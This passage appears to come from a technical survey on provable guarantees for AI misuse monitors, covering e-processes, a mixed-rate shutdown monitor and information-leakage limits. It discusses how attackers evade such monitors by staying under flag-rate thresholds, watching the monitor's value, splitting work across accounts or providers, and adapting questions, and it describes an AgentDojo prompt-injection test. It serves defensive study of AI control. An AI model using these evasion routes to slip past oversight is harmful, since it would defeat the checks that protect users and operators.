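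Attackers can also send parts of a task to different companies. Anthropic could see only the use of Claude in the espionage campaign, so it could not have counted any work the group did with other models. Companies can warn one another after they discover an attack, as Anthropic did in this case, but that is slower than having a monitor block requests as they arrive. Two companies would have to share information about customers whom neither has reason to suspect to catch a task divided between them while it is under way.

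The victim may have some of the missing evidence. In DecompBench, the agent's separate actions all affect the same databases and files, so the organization that owns them could notice a pattern that the model's provider sees only in pieces. This doesn't help when the attack's final product is knowledge. In the experiment by Jones and colleagues, an open-weight model carried out the harmful step, and an attacker can run such a model on a private computer without leaving a record with any provider.

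## What can be proved about an attacker who adapts

The threshold guarantee limits harm itself, even against an attacker who adapts, but it holds only if the score is faithful, the steps are bounded and coverage is full. Other guarantees require less but limit something narrower: how often harmless users set off an alarm, how many harmful events happen before a shutdown, or how much a series of answers reveals.

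### An alarm that rarely sounds on harmless traffic

Suppose a classifier flags a harmless user's next message with a probability of at most 10%, whatever the user wrote before. Imagine a gambler who starts with one dollar and bets, before every message, that the classifier will flag it. A flag multiplies the gambler's money by 1.9, and a message without a flag multiplies it by 0.9. At a flag rate of exactly 10% the bet is fair, because the average multiplier is

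$$0.1 \times 1.9 + 0.9 \times 0.9 = 1.$$

At a lower rate, the gambler loses money on average. The monitor tracks the gambler's money and raises an alarm when it reaches 20 dollars.

A harmless user has at most a 5% chance of ever setting off this alarm, however long the conversation runs. If the gambler stops as soon as the money reaches 20 dollars, the average final amount is still at most one dollar, because stopping early cannot make fair bets profitable on average. The gambler can never owe money, so if more than 5% of harmless conversations reached 20 dollars, the average would be more than 5% of 20 dollars, which is one dollar.

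Statisticians call the gambler's money an e-process. In general, an e-process for harmless traffic is a quantity $W_t$ that is never negative and satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}[W_\tau] \le 1$$

for every stopping time $\tau$ and every distribution that counts as harmless. A stopping time is any rule for when to stop that uses only what has happened so far. Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues (2022), in *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference*, review the theory, which goes back to the mathematician Jean Ville. Ville's inequality (1939) states that for any e-process and any $\alpha$ between 0 and 1,

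$$\mathbb{P}(W_t \ge 1/\alpha \ \text{for some } t) \le \alpha.$$

With $\alpha = 0.05$, the alarm level is 20, as in the example. *Real-time Program Evaluation using Anytime-valid Rank Tests* (2025) explains the inequality with $\alpha = 0.5$ as saying that the chance of ever doubling your money in a series of fair bets is at most one half.

Markov's inequality gives the same limit for a single moment chosen in advance. The book *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) describes Ville's inequality as the version that holds at all times at once. This matters because a monitor checks after every message, and each check gives an ordinary statistical test another chance of a false alarm. *Who Drifted* (2026), a study of detecting changes in automated evaluation systems, measured this effect on data in which nothing had changed. A standard test over a moving window raised false alarms on 75%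 of the data streams from one dataset and 67% from another, compared with 3% for an e-process.

Five flags in a row raise the gambler's money to 24.8 dollars and set off the alarm. Eight flags among 20 messages also set it off, at the latest by the last message, when the gambler would have about 48 dollars. Two flags among 20 messages, the most a harmless user would be expected to average, leave the gambler with about 54 cents.

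The gambler can also change the size of each bet based on earlier messages, as long as the bet is fair given everything that has happened so far. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, use this freedom for audits in which the auditor picks each test case after seeing the previous results. An operator could likewise adjust the bets to a user's behaviour without losing the guarantee.

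For a stricter limit of 0.1%, the alarm level rises to 1,000, and reaching it takes 11 flagged messages in a row instead of five. The level of $1/\alpha$ is somewhat higher than necessary, partly because real conversations end and partly because the money usually jumps past the alarm level instead of landing exactly on it. *The Exact Ville Identity with Applications to E-Values* (2026) shows that an operator who fixes the number of checks in advance can use a lower level.

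The guarantee depends on the 10% limit being right for every harmless user. A security researcher with a long list of alarming questions may exceed it, and then the bets favour the gambler. The same can happen when a developer estimates the odds from data, as *E-valuator* (2025) does. The more elaborate monitors that Schirmer and colleagues compared with simple thresholds come from that paper. In their comparison, the version that treated the estimated odds as exact broke its false-alarm limit, while a version that corrected for estimation error kept to its limit.

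### Why it promises nothing about missed attacks

Ville's inequality applies only to harmless traffic. Ramdas and colleagues note that a process always equal to 1 satisfies the definition. A monitor built on it would never raise an alarm, so it would meet every false-alarm limit and miss every attack. *Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models* (2026) therefore defines a valid monitor by its false-alarm probability and treats fast detection as a separate goal.

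How fast the gambler's money grows during an attack depends on the share $p$ of messages that the classifier flags. On average, its logarithm changes per message by

$$p \ln 1.9 + (1-p)\ln 0.9.$$

If the classifier flags 30% of an attacker's messages, the money reaches 20 dollars after about 25 messages. But the expression is negative for any $p$ below about 14%. An attacker with 12% of messages flagged exceeds the limit for harmless users, yet if flags are independent, has at least a 76% chance of never setting off the alarm, even in an endless conversation. An attacker who can see the money can do better by sending mild messages whenever the total approaches 20 dollars.

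The problem also appears in practice. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, 2026) tested an e-process against the theft of a model's weights. The e-process raised no false alarms but missed the most patient attackers.

### A limit on the number of harmful events

The gap between 10% and 14% exists because the gambler bets on a single alternative. The multipliers 1.9 and 0.9 suit an attacker whom the classifier flags 19% of the time, since $0.19/0.10 = 1.9$ and $0.81/0.90 = 0.9$, but the same bets lose money against an attacker flagged much less often.

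*Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (Singh, 2026) closes the gap by spreading the money over many alternatives. Its monitor also counts actual harmful events instead of a classifier's flags. An AI system carries out up to $n$ tasks, and a trusted check records after each one whether a harmful event occurred. The operator chooses a reference rate $p_0$, which should be at least the rate of such events without an attacker.

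Now imagine $n$ gamblers, each with an equal share of one dollar. Each bets on a different rate $r_j$, and the rates are evenly spaced between $p_0$ and 1. A harmful event multiplies the money of gambler $j$ by $u_j = r_j/p_0$, and a task without one multiplies it by $v_j = (1-r_j)/(1-p_0)$. After $t$ tasks with $K_t$ harmful events, their combined money is

$$M_t = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} u_j^{K_t}\, v_j^{\,t-K_t}.$$

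The operator permanently shuts the system down when $M_t$ reaches $1/\alpha$. An average of e-processes is an e-process, so if there is no attacker, the probability that $M_t$ ever reaches $1/\alpha$ is at most $\alpha$.

This monitor also limits what an attacker can do. If $n$ is at least 8 and $t$ is the number of tasks that the system completes before the shutdown or the end, then

$$K_t - p_0 t \ \le\ \sqrt{\frac{n}{2}\left(\ln\frac{n}{\alpha} + \frac{1-p_0}{4p_0}\right)} + 1.$$

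The left side is the excess, the number of harmful events beyond what the reference rate would produce.

The proof follows the gambler whose guess was closest to the actual rate of harmful events. As long as no alarm has sounded, the gamblers' combined money is below $1/\alpha$, so none of them has multiplied their starting share by $n/\alpha$ or more. If harmful events have occurred in a fraction $\hat p > p_0$ of the $t$ tasks so far, some gambler bet on almost exactly that rate. Apart from a small correction for the spacing between rates, this gambler has multiplied their starting share by at least $e^{2t(\hat p - p_0)^2}$. So $2t(\hat p - p_0)^2$ is less than about $\ln(n/\alpha)$, and rearranging gives the limit on the excess, $t(\hat p - p_0)$. The final 1 in the limit accounts for the harmful event that sets off the alarm.

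This part of the argument uses no probabilities. It holds for every possible sequence of events, so the attacker's knowledge and strategy make no difference.

### What the limit is worth

For 100 tasks, a reference rate of 0.225 and $\alpha = 0.05$, the formula gives an excess of at most 21.57 events. Singh also calculated the best strategy for an attacker who sees the monitor's current value and can raise the rate of harmful events up to 88%. That strategy produces an average excess of 13.73 events.

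Against a monitor that bets only on a harm rate of 88%, the attacker's best strategy achieves 35.22. Each task with a harmful event multiplies the monitor's money by 3.91 and each task without one multiplies it by 0.155, so the money shrinks on average unless harm occurs in more than 57.8% of tasks. An attacker can stay just below that rate, which is more than twice the reference rate, for as long as the system runs.

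The mixed monitor's advantage grows with the number of tasks. Over 10,000 tasks, it limits the total excess to about 257, so the permitted excess per task falls from 0.22 to less than 0.03. A monitor that bets on 88% would allow a total of about 3,500 if the attacker kept up the same excess per task.

The limit has to grow somewhat with the number of tasks. If harmless operation produces events at the reference rate, chance alone shifts their number by about 4 over 100 tasks and about 42 over 10,000, so a monitor that rarely stops a harmless system has to tolerate deviations at least that large. CUSUM can keep the excess below a fixed number, but it will eventually raise a false alarm on harmless traffic at the reference rate.

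The formula limits only the excess over the reference rate $p_0$, not the total number of events. If $p_0$ is 0.225, 100 tasks may include about 44 events (22.5 plus the excess), and 10,000 tasks may include about 2,500. If the true rate without an attacker is 0.10, the attacker gains another 0.125 events per task, or 1,250 over 10,000 tasks, almost five times the limit of 257 on the excess. Setting $p_0$ closer to the true rate reduces this slack, but if $p_0$ falls below the true rate, the false-alarm guarantee no longer holds.

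Coverage is also still required, because the shutdown must stop the attacker and not just one account. For 1,000 tasks in a single account, the limit on the excess is about 74. If those tasks are split evenly across ten accounts, the limits add up to about 216, and there is no limit for an attacker who can always open another account.

### A test against an informed attacker

Singh tested the monitor on banking tasks in AgentDojo, a simulated environment for AI agents. A language model played the attacker and chose before each task whether to tamper with the material the agent would read. It had access to the monitor's exact rule and current value, and after each task it received the result of any attack. A separate program checked the final state of the simulated account for forbidden changes. The experiment had 48 sets of runs, and all the runs in a set used the same 24 tasks. The reference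 rate was 0.05, and the fixed monitor bet on a rate of 50%.

| Monitor | Violations per run | Tasks completed | Runs shut down | Tasks that the attacker tampered with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.00 | 24.00 | 0 of 48 | 99% |
| Mixed rates | 3.81 | 12.21 | 45 of 48 | 68% |
| Fixed rate | 4.71 | 16.69 | 38 of 48 | 58% |

The mixed monitor reduced violations by 68%, but the agent completed only about half of the tasks. At the unmonitored rate of one violation per two tasks, the 12.21 tasks it completed would have produced about 6.1 violations. Early shutdown accounts for roughly 5.9 of the 8.2 violations avoided, and the attacker's greater caution accounts for the other 2.3. Neither monitor raised an alarm in the 48 runs without an attack.

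These figures are measurements and do not follow from the proven limit. For 24 tasks and a reference rate of 0.05, the formula allows an excess of 12.45, which is more than the total number of violations without a monitor.

A more skilful attacker would also have done better. Singh calculates that, if half of all attempts succeed, the best strategy would average 5.62 violations per run against the mixed monitor and 5.92 against the fixed one. Over so few tasks, the mixed monitor's advantage against the best attacker is only 0.30 violations per run, a third of the measured difference.

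### When nobody can count the harm

The proposition requires a reliable record of every harmful event. A bank can check whether money has moved, but a company that provides a chatbot usually has only a harm score, which is an estimate. If a monitor recorded a random half of the harmful events, the limit of about 44 recorded events in 100 tasks would allow about 88 real ones. If the attacker could choose events that the monitor misses, the proposition would not limit the number of harmful events.

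Even a perfect record does not help if a single harmful event is too many. With 100 tasks and a reference rate of 0.225, two harmful events in a row bring the combined money to about 8 dollars and a third brings it to about 28, so no alarm can sound before the third event. The guarantee suits harms that an operator can tolerate in small numbers, such as minor fraud or spam, but not instructions for a weapon, where the first complete answer may do all the damage.

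### How much a series of answers reveals

When the harm is knowledge, a provider can try to limit what the answers teach. Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, a successor to *LLM Censorship*, propose a measure for this. Suppose that an attacker wants the answer to a forbidden question and gives the correct answer a probability of $b$ before using the model and $b'$ afterwards. The impermissible information leakage is

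$$b' \log_2 \frac{b'}{b}.$$

An increase from 0.1 to 0.9 leaks 2.85 bits. An increase from 0.001 to 0.009 is also ninefold but leaks only 0.03 bits, because the attacker still has almost no idea which answer is correct. The two results differ because the formula multiplies the logarithm by $b'$.

The measure covers all the answers together, so it can capture harm that no single message contains. The paper's experiments included biology questions that a safety filter flagged in their plain form. On these questions, a decomposition attack leaked more than twice as much as a jailbreak method. The filters raised an average of 0.34 flags per attack with one attacking model and 0.03 with another.

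A provider does not know what an attacker already believes. Glukhov and colleagues therefore ask for a limit $\lambda$ on the average leakage of any single question, for every starting belief in a stated collection. They show that a provider can meet it with a randomised response, a technique that survey researchers use to protect people's privacy. The model's answer goes to the user with probability $\rho$, and otherwise the user receives an empty reply. If the most revealing question would leak $\ell$ on average without this protection, the provider sets

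$$\rho = \min\left(1, \frac{\lambda}{\ell}\right).$$

With $\ell = 0.5$ bits and a limit of 0.05, the user receives one answer in ten. An empty reply reveals nothing, because the decision to send it does not depend on the answer's content.

### How the leaks add up

A user who asks the same question ten times has a 65% chance of receiving the answer at least once, which leaks 0.33 bits on average. That is below ten times the limit, or 0.5 bits. Glukhov and colleagues state a theorem for any list of $k$ questions that the attacker fixes in advance. The total leakage is at most

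$$k\lambda + \text{a dependence term}.$$

The dependence term measures how much the answers reveal about one another once the forbidden answer is known. It is zero if the forbidden answer determines every other answer. It can be large for an encrypted text and its key, which together reveal the whole forbidden answer although neither reveals any of it alone.

The theorem has a gap because its proof requires leakage to count changes in belief about every possible answer, but the definition counts only the forbidden ones. For example, three candidate answers might have probabilities of 10%, 45% and 45%, with only the first forbidden. One question reveals whether the second candidate is correct, and another reveals whether the third is. Each question leaks 0.086 bits on average. The candidates determine both replies, so the dependence term is zero, and if no other question leaks more, the theorem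 limits the total to 0.17 bits. But the two replies together always identify the correct candidate, which leaks 0.33 bits on average, and decomposition attacks exploit this kind of situation.

The theorem holds if leakage is measured by mutual information, the standard measure of how much one thing reveals about another, which counts changes in belief about all the candidates. Mutual information is never smaller than the impermissible leakage, so a limit on mutual information also limits the impermissible leakage. But it counts harmless learning as well. Glukhov and colleagues chose the narrower measure, impermissible leakage, because an attacker who becomes confident of a permissible answer has done no harm.

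### Questions that depend on earlier answers

The theorem covers only fixed lists of questions, and an adaptive attacker does not use one. Suppose a secret is in one of 1,000 files, the other 999 contain convincing decoys, and one further question reveals which file is the right one. At the outset, no single question reveals more than a tiny amount about the secret. An attacker who must choose two questions in advance can ask where the secret is and open one file at random, which works one time in 1,000. An attacker who reads the first answer before choosing the second question succeeds every time.

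The same divide appears in other systems. *ConfGuard* (2026), a monitor for AI agents that plan machine maintenance, has a proven bound on a hidden attacker who gets one attempt, but an attacker who replans in every monitoring period drifts past it. In *Bits Leaked per Query*, Kaneko and Baldwin (2025) tested attacks on seven language models and found that fixed lists needed far more queries than adaptive attacks.

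Kaneko and Baldwin also use the argument that extends the limit to adaptive attackers. By the chain rule for mutual information, the total is the sum of what each answer adds to the ones before it:

$$I(T; Z_1, \dots, Z_k) = \sum_{i=1}^{k} I(T; Z_i \mid Z_1, \dots, Z_{i-1}).$$

Here $T$ is the secret and $Z_i$ is the $i$-th reply. If no reply can add more than $\lambda$, whatever the attacker has already learned, the total over $k$ replies is at most $k\lambda$ for any strategy, and the bound needs no dependence term. This condition is much stricter than a limit on what each question would reveal if it were asked first. In the example of the files, someone who knows which file to open learns the whole secret by opening it, so $\lambda$ would have to be as large as the secret.

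Under this stricter condition, a limit on leakage becomes a limit on success. If the secret is one of $N$ equally likely possibilities, an attacker who wants to identify it with an error rate of at most $\delta$ needs at least

$$\frac{(1-\delta)\log_2 N - 1}{\lambda}$$

questions. With a million possibilities, a 10% error rate and a limit of 0.05 bits, that is 339 questions. The provider therefore also has to cap the number of questions, and the cap has to cover everyone who works together. With 20 accounts that the provider cannot link, 17 questions from each would be enough to reach that number.

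### The cost to honest users

If empty replies are worthless, a randomised response multiplies the model's usefulness by $\rho$. With $\rho = 0.1$, honest users lose nine answers in ten. To keep the total leak below 0.5 bits over 100 questions, a provider would need a limit of 0.005 bits per question. If the most revealing question leaks 0.5 bits, users would then receive only one answer in 100.

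A provider could apply the method only to questions whose answers reveal a lot, but it would need to know which ones those are. That requires an accurate measure of how much each answer helps an attacker, which harm scores fail to provide. The value of $\ell$ has the same weakness. An attacker who already has every piece but one may learn everything from a single harmless-looking answer, so a provider that wants to protect against such attackers has to set $\ell$ very high and answer almost nothing.

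Glukhov and colleagues prove that any method that meets the leakage limit, however sophisticated, restricts how useful the replies can be. Honest users can learn a lot only about questions that knowing the forbidden answer would not settle, or from replies that make an attacker more confident of a permissible answer. A vaccine researcher whose questions overlap heavily with an attacker's would therefore learn little more than the attacker does.

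The table sets these guarantees beside the ones from earlier sections.

| Guarantee | Main assumptions | What it limits | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold on a harm score | Faithful score, bounded steps, full coverage, immediate stop | Total harm | False alarms, and all harm if an assumption fails |
| Running total (CUSUM) | None about the attacker | Total score without an alarm | Harm that the score misses, and growth with every message |
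| Certified multi-turn robustness | A known minimum chance that each turn is safe, and attackers who change only a few characters | Chance of an unsafe reply | Attacks that change the meaning of messages |
| E-process with an alarm at $1/\alpha$ | A correct limit on how often the classifier flags harmless messages | Chance that a harmless user ever sets off the alarm | Every missed attack |
| Mixed-rate monitor (Singh) | A trusted record of every harmful event and a permanent shutdown | Harmful events above the reference rate | The first few events, events within the reference rate, and new accounts |
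| Leakage limit, measured as mutual information | A limit per question that holds whatever the attacker has learned, and a cap on questions across all accounts | Total information that the attacker gains from the model | Knowledge from other sources, and most of the model's usefulness on sensitive subjects |
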